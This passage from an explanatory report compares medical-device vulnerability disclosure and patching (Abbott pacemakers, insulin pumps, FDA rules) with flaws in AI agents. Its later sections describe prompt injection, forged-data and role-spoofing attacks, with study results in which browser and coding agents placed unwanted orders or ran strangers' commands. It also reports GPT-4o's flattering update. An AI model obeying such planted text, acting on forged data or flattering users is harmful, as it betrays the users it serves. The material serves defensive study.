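The report described one attack that would make an implant malfunction and another that would drain its battery, but omitted the technical steps. St. Jude called the allegations false and misleading, and said draining a battery would take hundreds of hours of continuous signalling from close by. In September it sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation in a federal court in Minnesota.

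Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Kevin Fu, who had worked on the 2013 interference study, then examined the evidence for the malfunction. They got the same error messages from a working device that was not connected to heart tissue. They concluded that the evidence did not show whether the claim was true. In October, consultants hired for the defence in the lawsuit reported that they had reproduced attacks on the devices.

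The FDA confirmed security weaknesses in the implants and their home transmitter in January 2017, shortly after Abbott bought St. Jude. In August it said that an outsider could use commercially available equipment to change a pacemaker's programming, which could drain the battery quickly or pace the heart wrongly (The Washington Times, 2017). The battery claim had therefore been substantially right. The FDA did not endorse the disputed claim about error messages, and neither it nor Abbott knew of any harm to a patient. St. Jude had also recalled some devices in October 2016 because their batteries could run down early, but the cause was a manufacturing defect, not an attack.

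An FDA warning letter to Abbott in April 2017 lends some support to MedSec's suspicions. St. Jude had received an outside assessment of its security risks in 2014, and the FDA found that the company had not properly incorporated the results into its own risk ratings.

Even so, MedSec had another way to deal with an unresponsive maker. It could have reported the flaws to CERT/CC, whose default of publishing after 45 days would have put a public deadline on St. Jude without a bet on its share price. The bet also made the warning less credible. A short seller profits from alarm whether or not it is justified, so doctors and patients had good reason to discount a report that turned out to be partly true.

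### Warning patients without frightening them

St. Jude's patients learned of the problem from a stock-market report and then heard the company deny it. In September 2019 the FDA asked its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee how to warn patients better, at a meeting titled "Communication That Empowers Patients". The task was to alert patients adequately without causing panic, according to Medtech Insight's *Let's Talk About Cybersecurity*. The FDA asked about the content, wording and timing of warnings, patients' worries when a maker changes a device they depend on, and the role that others, such as doctors, should play.

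Panic is a medical risk here because a frightened patient might unplug a home monitor that would have caught a dangerous rhythm, or ask a surgeon to replace an implant that works. In two alerts that year, the FDA told people with Conexus implants to keep them, but in June it recommended that users of certain older MiniMed insulin pumps replace them with better protected models. The difference makes sense because a pump user can swap devices at home, while an implant patient needs an operation. A warning that gave only the severity score would have left out the risk of replacing the device.

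The FDA's October 2021 advice paper favours plain wording, an account of the device's benefits alongside the risk, and candour about what is not yet known. Timing is the harder problem. Warning patients before any repair or control exists leaves them with nothing to do but worry, while waiting for the repair leaves them exposed without their knowledge. As a compromise, the FDA's 30-day step calls for an early notice that includes whatever protective measures the maker can already offer.

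### When is a misled AI agent a flaw?

Some weaknesses in AI agents fit the established process well because they are ordinary flaws in the software around the model. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports on dozens that the security company Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol. The AI developer Anthropic introduced this standard in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Makers have fixed the five flaws that Alt Security has made public, but many of those it reported privately have not been fixed.

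Deciding what to do is harder when every program works as designed but the model is misled by what it reads. A forged command to an unprotected insulin pump works every time, whereas a misleading web page may steer an agent in only some attempts, because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run.

Suppose a malicious page succeeds once in 20 tries on average, and each try is independent. A developer who tests the report ten times has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of seeing nothing wrong. An attacker who shows an agent the page 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could therefore close the report in good faith while the attack remains practical. A useful report on an agent has to include the number of trials as well as an example.

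Developers differ on which weaknesses their reward programmes cover. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety bug bounty, which pays people who report weaknesses. It covers text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time, which would exclude the invented page. Google's AI reward programme, opened in October 2025, covers text that makes an assistant take a harmful action, such as unlocking someone's door. Google treats a model's false statements as ordinary feedback. An agent that takes a damaging action because a database gave it a wrong number does not clearly fit either category.

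In May, Anthropic (2026) moved outside reports about its own systems into its bug bounty programme. A developer that accepts reports from outsiders can still decide that a reported behaviour needs no fix. Infosecurity Magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had declined to fix a flaw in Claude's desktop extensions that an attacker could exploit without any click from the user.

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. They want people who find flaws to use a standard form that records the system, the policy the behaviour violates, and how common and severe the problem is. They ask developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not only conventional security flaws, and to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. They also propose shared infrastructure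 to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because the same trick often works on several companies' models.

The case for that last proposal is especially strong for agents. A pump maker can usually tell which of its pumps contain a faulty radio protocol, but a developer who learns that a certain kind of text misleads its model has no comparable list of other companies whose models have the same weakness. The main difficulty is the work of checking reports, because a wider definition of a flaw brings in more of them, many of them arguable, and someone has to run the trials.

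### More reports than people can check

Open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely available software, already face this problem with flaws found by AI. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By October, its models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

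Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 entries marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet reported.

The 217 fixed flaws are about 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, but no human has checked most of those. They are about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count on its dashboard, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 include only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. In May the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%, so the share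 has about doubled. The 12% is the better measure of repairs, but more than 4,400 reported flaws still have no patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also points to 1,654 entries marked as duplicates. Garrity takes them as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so these entries cannot show that other people found the same flaws. An earlier review supports his point better, because VulnCheck found several flaws that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, and Anthropic sells the models.

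Maintainers do much of the work of checking reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, he and his tools had examined 34 of them. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. Finders and maintainers also often disagree on severity. According to Cornelißen, one analysis found that Claude, Anthropic's model, rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

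Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so these flaws skip the private stage of coordinated disclosure. The project reasons that confidential handling takes effort a small team should save for dangerous flaws. As a result, the finder's severity rating, which is often too high, determines which reports stay secret.

### How much detail to publish, and when

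The flood of reports has led finders to set shorter deadlines. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, publishes full details 90 days after it notifies the maker, even if the maker has no fix. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* cuts the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for the flaws that its models find.

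| Who sets the clock | Time allowed | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2016 guidance | 30 days to tell customers, 60 to repair | The maker must report to the FDA |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | CERT/CC publishes |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Project Zero publishes full details |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Anthropic publishes, though it may extend the deadline |

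These deadlines can conflict for medical devices, which often contain software components from other companies. By 2028, a device maker that learned of a flaw in a component on the same day as its supplier could meet the FDA's schedule and still send out its repair 30 days after Project Zero had published the details. Anthropic allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Project Zero makes exceptions only where publication would probably cause widespread harm, and has made five in 12 years.

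The main argument for publishing is that makers respond to it. The FDA says it learned of the weaknesses in Hospira's drug pumps and St. Jude's implants after outsiders had released information. Publishing details also lets others correct mistakes. The Michigan researchers could test the malfunction claim because Muddy Waters had shown the error messages, and Claroty could dispute the intent behind the Contec monitor's hidden function because CISA had described what the function did.

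Another argument is that AI shortens the time a flaw can stay secret. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* why Project Zero no longer gives users 30 extra days to install a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw. She argues that attackers with language models can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so the delay gives users a false sense of security. She calls this model of attackers "reasonable, though imperfect".

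Anthropic accepts much of the same reasoning but will still wait 30 days after a patch before it shares full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a longer wait when a patch is unusually hard to deploy. The disagreement is over how often attackers exploit such flaws. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. For most flaws, a few weeks' delay does little harm to defenders and avoids giving attackers a ready-made method to use against people who are slow to update. A delay probably protects patients more than it does users of open-source software, because a heart implant's firmware reaches clinics through the maker's own equipment, so attackers have fewer chances to compare the old and new versions.

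The case for withholding information is strongest for the attack steps. Patients and hospitals can protect themselves if they know which model is affected, what could happen and what to do, and they can be told all of this without an explanation of how to carry out the attack. Medtronic defended the Conexus implants partly by arguing that an attacker would need rare knowledge, but publishing the steps would make that knowledge common.

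A finder can prove a discovery without revealing it, as Anthropic does with its ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full write-up. When it later publishes the write-up, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. MedSec could have used the same method to establish what it knew and when, then given St. Jude a deadline. But a hash does not protect patients in the meantime, so it needs to be paired with an early warning.

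The balance is different for AI agents because a text that misleads one company's agent may work on a competitor's the day it is published, even if the first company has already fixed its own. Finders could reduce that danger by reporting to several developers at once, as Longpre and colleagues propose. Their public advisory could then leave out the text and describe what the agent was reading, which tools it had, what it did, and in how many trials out of the total. A business could use these details to decide whether to take a tool away from its agents.

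## Why do fixes take so long to reach patients, and is it different for AI agents?

Once a maker has published a repair, someone still has to install it. For a pacemaker, that takes a clinic visit, a doctor who thinks the repair is worthwhile and a patient who agrees. AI agents avoid most of these obstacles when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can replace it for everyone at once, although the replacement may not remove the weakness.

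### The Abbott pacemaker update

In August 2017, a year after the short seller's report on St. Jude Medical, Abbott had a fix ready for St. Jude's pacemakers. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) lists three weaknesses that MedSec had found. Someone nearby could bypass the pacemaker's authentication and send it commands. The pacemaker also did not limit requests to wake its radio, so repeated requests could drain the battery, and two models sent patient information without encryption. CISA judged that an attack would take high skill.

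The update makes a pacemaker communicate only with equipment that can show it has authorisation, and limits which commands the pacemaker accepts by radio. The FDA approved it on 23 August, and Abbott released it on 29 August. About 465,000 people in the United States had the affected pacemakers, according to CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, which reproduces the FDA's notice. Officially this was a recall, but Abbott and the FDA both advised against replacing any implant because of it (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*).

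A doctor or technician installs the update by placing a wand over the implant. This takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker runs in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute. It then returns to the patient's own settings. The FDA published the malfunction rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates, and the last column below applies them to all 465,000 patients:

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number if everyone had the update |
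|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | none reported | – |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

The FDA advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit, rather than asking them to call patients in. It advised considering how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was and what the patient wanted. For people who could not do without pacing, it suggested installing the update where staff had temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker at hand.

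Most patients did not get the firmware upgrade, at least at first. Leslie Saxon, a cardiologist who chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, reported that about 25% of patients who had visited a clinic since the FDA's notice had received it (Saxon, in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*). The share of all patients was lower, because that figure leaves out people who had not yet had a visit. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) cites her study of doctors' and patients' choices, *Factors Influencing the Decision to Proceed to Firmware Upgrades to Implanted Pacemakers* (Saxon, 2018, in the journal Circulation), for the same 25% and for the absence of any pacing failure.

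The lack of failures is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the rarest malfunction, complete loss of function. At a rate of 0.003%, even 50,000 updates would cause only one or two such cases on average.

Abbott's earlier patch for the home transmitter spread much faster. Abbott sent it over the network in January 2017, and within two months it had reached about 300,000 transmitters, more than 80% of those used by actively monitored patients. Nobody had to travel or make a decision, and a transmitter that failed would have been easy to replace.

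### A known risk against an unknown one

Some cardiologists decided against the update, including several quoted in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2017. Bruce Lerman, chief of cardiology at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, said the benefit did not necessarily outweigh the risk. John Mandrola, a heart rhythm specialist in Louisville, discussed the update only with patients who asked about it. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital worried about harming a patient who had been doing well and had "a one-in-a-billion chance" of a cyberattack.

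Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the security risk "unacceptable" and warned doctors not to assume it was too low to matter. But the FDA could not make patients accept the update. By then the agency's database held at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none involving serious harm.

Doctors had a published failure rate for the update but no estimate of the risk of leaving the device unpatched. *Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* identifies this imbalance as a reason some clinicians may advise against patching at all.

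Let *u* be the chance that the update destroys the pacemaker's function, and *a* the chance that someone successfully attacks the pacemaker during the rest of its life if it isn't updated. If both outcomes are equally harmful and the update stops every attack, the patient should get the update when *a* is greater than *u*. The FDA's figure for *u* is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. If *a* were one in a billion, the update would be 30,000 times as likely to harm the patient as an attack, and Zweibel would be right.

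But nobody had measured *a*, and we can't determine it from the absence of known attacks. If the risk were one in a million, 465,000 patients would suffer fewer than one attack on average, so doctors would probably still have seen none.

A failed update is also less harmful than an attack, because it happens in front of medical staff, while an attack could happen anywhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient who depends on pacing has a 1 in 100 chance of dying if the pacemaker fails in a prepared clinic and a 1 in 2 chance if an attacker disables it somewhere else. The update is then worthwhile whenever *a* exceeds 0.003% × 0.01 / 0.5, or about 1 in 1.7 million.

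The pacemaker's age matters because a patient faces the update's risk once but the risk of attack for as long as the pacemaker is in use. A patient whose pacemaker is due for replacement within months gains little from the update, since the new one will come with the repair installed. A patient whose pacemaker has ten years left gains much more, partly because someone might publish a method that makes attacks easier during that time. Refusing the update was therefore reasonable for patients with old pacemakers, but the FDA's argument for updating was stronger when the pacemaker was new and the clinic was ready for a failure.

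Waiting also carried a danger that neither side counted. In April 2018, Abbott released a similar update for 11 families of defibrillator, as reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (Qian, Channels, Gaeta and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who went to an emergency department after her defibrillator shocked her twice without warning. Her home transmitter had the 2017 patch, but her implant still had its old firmware.

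The implant had registered several interrupted connections with the transmitter as a possible attack and switched to backup mode. In that mode it shocked any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute, and the patient had a known condition that could push her heart rate over 150. The implant did not record her heart during the shocks, so this explanation is an inference, though a convincing one.

Qian and colleagues found that this was the first reported case, but they estimated that almost 75% of the affected defibrillators had the same mismatch between new transmitter software and old firmware. Only 24% of eligible devices had the firmware update. A doctor who postponed the update might think nothing had changed for the patient, even though the equipment around the implant had already changed.

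Updates can also introduce errors. FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* reports that in 2026 Boston Scientific began installing a second firmware update on its ACCOLADE pacemakers to correct unintended behaviour caused by the first. The case involved a battery problem, not security, but it supports the cardiologists' general caution about changing the software in a working implant.

### When a device cannot take the repair

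Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm insulin pumps had a weakness that let an outsider change their settings. This could cause dangerously low blood sugar or, if the insulin stopped, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reports that no update could adequately reduce the risk, so Medtronic recalled 11 models in June 2019 and patients had to wait for replacement pumps. In the meantime, the FDA told patients to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private, respond to its alarms and check their glucose regularly.

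Replacing a device removes the old weakness completely, but each patient has to learn to use the new one, and people who never hear of the recall keep the old one.

Regulatory review accounts for less of the delay than one might expect. *Cybersecurity of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Slotwiner, Ray and colleagues, 2020) reports that the FDA treats most routine security updates as improvements that need no advance notice or approval. Abbott's pacemaker update did need approval, but the company released it six days after approval. The preceding year was taken up partly by the public dispute and partly by engineering that differed between products. Abbott produced separate firmware for four families of pacemaker, and the defibrillators took eight months longer. The American Hospital Association (2018) reported that the defibrillator update also included an alert for a battery fault.

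The age of hospital equipment is a larger obstacle. Slotwiner and colleagues note that hospitals expect it to last 15 to 20 years, but its software usually becomes obsolete much sooner, and the software's maker then stops fixing new weaknesses. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware, which locked computers and demanded payment, spread through Windows machines. Microsoft had already released a fix, but some organisations had not installed it and others had Windows versions too old for support. More than 48 UK hospitals lost the use of systems, and in the United States the malware infected machines that inject dye for medical scans.

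Device makers may also lose control of software they bought. Menon describes a 2019 warning about IPnet, networking software that remained in medical devices after its original supplier stopped supporting it. A hospital cannot easily tell from the outside which of its machines contain such software.

*Why many existing medical devices fall short*, published in Today's Medical Developments, reports that 53% of connected hospital devices have known critical weaknesses. This figure is a rough indication at best, because the article comes from Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services, and the count includes ordinary connected equipment as well as medical devices.

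Even when a fix exists, the hospital has to take the device out of use to install it, then check that the device still works. A ward with no spare monitor must either leave the flaw in place or leave a patient unmonitored. Attackers can cause worse interruptions. Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, told HealthTech (2026) that ransomware had already affected patient safety by cutting off devices and their data. He recommends that hospitals consider security when they plan replacements, which would spread the cost over years.

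Some hospitals don't know what to do. Groups representing healthcare providers and patients told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they had trouble understanding the government's notices about vulnerabilities.

Compensating controls can reduce the risk while a device remains unrepaired. The most direct is to close the route an attacker would use. For Abbott defibrillators that could not take the 2018 update, doctors could switch off radio communication, as Dick Cheney's doctors had done with his implant in 2007. This stops a remote attacker, but it also ends home monitoring, which Saxon associates with fewer hospital stays and deaths. Most patients would probably benefit more from monitoring than from protection against an unlikely attack.

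Hospitals can instead separate vulnerable machines from the rest of the network. The FDA recommended this for GE Healthcare's central monitoring stations in January 2020, when the company had promised a patch but not yet released it.

A maker can also protect old software by disabling functions the device doesn't need. In 2017 the manufacturer Dräger invited journalists to break into ventilators running a basic installation of Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting three years earlier, and they succeeded. Woods and colleagues report that neither the journalists nor professional testers could break into Dräger's own version over the network. The company had disabled unneeded functions, encrypted data in transit and isolated the networked parts from those that treat the patient. Because Dräger arranged the demonstration, it is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it shows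 that a device can be defended despite its age.

### What US law now requires

Congress addressed part of the problem in section 524B of the main US law on medical devices, the source of the 2023 duty to submit a plan for weaknesses found after sale. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. Besides that plan, a maker that wants to sell a new one must give the FDA:

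- evidence of processes that keep the device secure, with regular updates for known unacceptable weaknesses and, as soon as possible, an extra update for any critical one that could cause uncontrolled risk;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

With such a list, a manufacturer or hospital that learns of a flaw like the one in IPnet can look up which devices contain the component instead of examining each one.

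The FDA (2026) guidance covers more products than the statute, section 524B. It also applies to devices that do not need the agency's permission before sale, and to the device part of a combined product, such as a drug with its injector. Unlike section 524B, though, its recommendations are not binding.

Neither does much for the equipment already in hospitals and patients. Section 524B applies to older models only when the maker files a new application, and the maker of a discontinued model has little reason to file one. It also requires makers to offer updates but does not require hospitals, doctors or patients to install them, so the Abbott doctors would still have been free to make the same choice.

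### Repairing an AI agent

A developer that hosts its model can get fixes to its users much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about a day to restore the earlier version. It did not have to persuade users one at a time, as doctors did with Abbott's patients.

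Some customers of a hosted model still don't get a fix immediately. Developers offer businesses dated versions of their models so that an agent's behaviour doesn't change without warning. A business that stays on an old version keeps its weaknesses until it switches. Like the cardiologists, it may wait because the agent works and a new version could break something.

The larger difference is in what the update does. Abbott's firmware added a check that rejects unauthorised equipment. A developer that wants its agent to ignore malicious text usually collects examples of such text and retrains the model until it obeys them less often. Retraining adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, but adds no separate check for forbidden commands. The model still receives both its user's instructions and a stranger's web page as text, and has to judge which to follow.

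Retraining therefore only lowers an attack's success rate. If it reduces the success rate of the malicious page in the previous section from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, an attacker who shows the page 50 times has a 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%, chance of succeeding at least once, down from 92%. With 500 attempts, the chance is back to 92%. Needing ten times as many tries is a large obstacle if a person has to arrange each one, but a much smaller one if the page is on a website that thousands of agents visit.

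In November 2025 Anthropic reported that training and added safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1% in its own tests, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, including several that retrain the model. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The result is not direct evidence about later models, but it shows why a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

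Retraining can also change behaviour that was working well. OpenAI meant its April 2025 update to improve GPT-4o, but its pre-release tests missed that the update made the model flatter users. An agent retrained to distrust malicious text in documents may also ignore legitimate instructions. The hospital's stock agent might disregard a supplier's note that orders must now go through a new website, and the insulin would not arrive. Developers therefore need to test ordinary tasks as well as attacks after each repair, much as the FDA told doctors to check a pacemaker's settings after updating it.

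None of this reaches copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can release a better version but cannot change the copies on other people's computers. It also generally has no list of who has them, whereas Abbott's patients regularly visited clinics.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents running on R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the US models it tested. Copies of R1-0528 still in use have the same weakness, whatever DeepSeek has released since. But unlike the owner of a MiniMed pump, someone running a copy can retrain the model or change the software around it themselves.

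That software is often the best place for an urgent repair. If a malicious page can make an agent send a company's files to a stranger, the company can turn off the agent's external email that afternoon, without waiting for a new model. This compensating control works however the model responds to the page. Like switching off a defibrillator's radio, it also removes a useful function, because the agent can no longer send outsiders the emails that the company wanted it to send.

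### The update is an input too

Software updates are also inputs from outside the system, and an attacker who can forge one may gain more than an attacker who can forge a sensor reading. For example, in October 2018 the FDA warned about Medtronic programmers that, according to Menon, did not verify their private network connection before downloading software. Medtronic blocked those downloads, which closed the route to attackers but meant that its staff had to deliver updates by hand on a USB drive.

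*Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare* explains that if a manufacturer uses the same unprotected update mechanism in all its products, one forged update may work on every device. Fake firmware can also replace the software that checks glucose readings, whereas a fake reading misleads only one pump.

The usual defence is a digital signature. The maker uses a secret key to compute a code from the update, and the device uses a matching public key to check that the code matches the update. If anyone has altered the update, or made a new one without the secret key, the check fails and the device should refuse to install it. The device also has to refuse old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall genuine firmware with a known flaw. The check doesn't detect the maker's own mistakes, so the faulty update to the ACCOLADE pacemakers would have passed.

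An AI agent has more of these channels than a pacemaker does. Its behaviour can change when someone replaces the model, edits its standing instructions, changes a tool's description or adds to the notes it keeps between tasks. A business that downloads a model can compare its hash with the one the developer published, but a customer of a hosted model has to trust the developer.

Agents that write or run code may also install software themselves. They should treat a web page that recommends an urgent update like any other tool output, and install only packages whose signatures match a source their owner has already approved.

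## How can an AI agent be misled by what it reads or is told?

A user can give an agent a sensible task and still get a harmful result, because the agent also acts on text from people and programs the user did not choose. The hypothetical hospital agent that keeps a ward stocked with insulin reads supplier websites, invoices and a stock database, and any of them could mislead it.

A supplier's web page might contain a line ordering the agent to email the ward's purchase records to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it has wrongly treated text in its data as a command, which is called instruction injection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes the problem to systems that do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted outside data.

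An invoice might instead contain no command, only false data such as a forged bank account number. The agent pays the bill, as its user wanted, but the money goes to the forger. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents that work across many requests, gives a similar example, in which the agent follows the user's plan exactly but an attacker has chosen where a transfer goes.

The stock database might also be wrong by accident. If someone types 200 instead of 20, a tool that works correctly will still return the wrong number.

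Each case needs a different defence. A filter that looks for suspicious commands may catch instruction injection, but it won't catch a forged account number, which contains no command. Checking who supplied a value may expose the forged number, but not the typing error, because the mistyped value came from the right source.

### How far the comparison with medical devices goes

In terms of Jay Radcliffe's insulin pump findings, instruction injection corresponds to the false command, and false data to the false reading.

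AI agents differ from medical devices first in how they receive inputs. A false glucose reading can cause an insulin pump to give a wrong dose, but it cannot change a properly programmed pump's settings or silence its alarm, so the maker can protect commands and readings separately. A language model receives commands and data in one stream of text. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to give the user priority, but the model can misread the marks. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports settings in which text that misrepresented its source made Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 carry out an attacker's task more than 80% as often as when a real user requested it.

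The second difference is that an agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds in its data. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to apply whatever fix a project's maintainer recommends in an online discussion. The agent can't do this if it ignores every instruction in the discussion, so it has to decide whose instructions to follow. An attacker can then get the agent to obey a command by falsifying data, in this case the name of a comment's author.

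The third difference is that physical laws do not constrain the contents of free text. Blood glucose does not climb from 110 to 300 mg/dL in a minute, so a pump could reject a reading that shows such a jump. No similar limit applies to a supplier's account number or to whether a manager approved a change this morning.

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *NetInjectBench*, using agents that help run computer networks. They planted misleading text in tickets, alerts and similar material. Half of their 80 attack scenarios used blunt commands, and the other half used plausible claims, such as a fake approval or emergency. With no defence, three small open-weight models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 runs. These models are much weaker than current commercial ones, so the rate is weak evidence about how commercial models would behave. The more durable result is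 that none of the 240 attacks succeeded when separate software checked each proposed change against the official approval record. That protection assumes the attacker cannot write to the record.

### The false-data study

The most detailed evidence on false data comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They studied cases where a model mistakes a stranger's text for information from the agent's own tools, such as who sent an email or what each button on a web page does.

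The researchers demonstrated the problem on real products. Three browser agents (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) clicked buttons their users had not meant them to click. On a test shopping site, Claude in Chrome placed an order when asked to summarise customer reviews. Three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command because they attributed it to a project's maintainer. They also accepted a harmful code change after mistaking a forged record for the result of their own review. In every case the agent was still working on the task its user had set.

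The first experiment measured how easily models alone make this mistake. The researchers gave six models from late 2025 (two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) 157 test cases. Of these, 112 used records such as emails, calendar entries and code discussions, and 45 used web pages. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar held. An attack counted as successful if the model answered with the attacker's value.

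Attacks on the records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks on web pages succeeded 33.3% to 100% of the time. Without an attack, the models generally read well, answering 81.2% to 84.8% of the record questions and at least 97.8% of the web questions correctly.

The second experiment tested a working agent that ran on GPT-5.2, the larger of the two OpenAI models. The agent was given 96 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel settings. The researchers attacked it with 108 cases of false data and 935 existing cases of instruction injection, first with no added defence and then with several published defences.

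Without an added defence, instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of cases (two out of 935), while false data succeeded in 49.1%. Across all the defences, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and false data at most 50.0%.

That gap may be smaller than it appears. The 935 instruction cases came from a public test collection, so model developers have had time to train against such attacks, whereas the 108 false-data cases were new. Instruction attacks designed for this agent might succeed more than 0.2% of the time, as tailored attacks did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Even without the comparison, the false-data failure rate of one in two is high.

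### Which defences helped, and what they cost

Defences that look for bad instructions did almost nothing against false data. A filter that screens incoming text caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 false-data attacks. When another model checked whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, false-data attacks still succeeded 45.4% of the time, because the actions did fit the request and only the facts behind them were wrong. When the agent had to write its plan before reading any outside text, the rate was still 40.7%, because a sound plan can use a false value.

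The defences that did more restricted what false data could affect. For three of them, the researchers reported how many of the 96 ordinary tasks the agent still completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Defence added to the agent | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable labels on pieces of data | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
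| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Unpredictable labels work somewhat like a password, because a stranger who cannot guess them cannot easily pass off text as the tool's own data. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, already used such labels for the buttons on a page, and the attack on browser agents failed against it. The labels did not help when the agent had to total a whole list, because the agent included the false entry despite its wrong label.

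The action rules cut successful attacks by more than half with little downside, but someone has to write rules that fit every task. Strict tracking, which follows each piece of data back to its origin (its provenance) and blocks risky uses, stopped all 108 attacks but cut the agent's completed tasks from 83 to 35. A looser version of the same system let through 23.1% of attacks, which the researchers blamed on a programming error that made the system lose track of where some data had come from.

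They also tried deleting suspicious characters from untrusted text before the six models read it. On the record questions, this cut attack success to 3.0% or less, but accuracy without an attack fell to between 67.9% and 72.3%. Ordinary text such as web addresses and file names also needs those characters.

No option gave complete protection without major drawbacks, and the right choice depends on what the agent can do. Unpredictable labels are probably enough for an agent that summarises reviews, provided it cannot also make purchases. The case for strict tracking is stronger for an agent that transfers money, even if a person then has to do many of the tasks.

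### Why user approval did not stop the attacks

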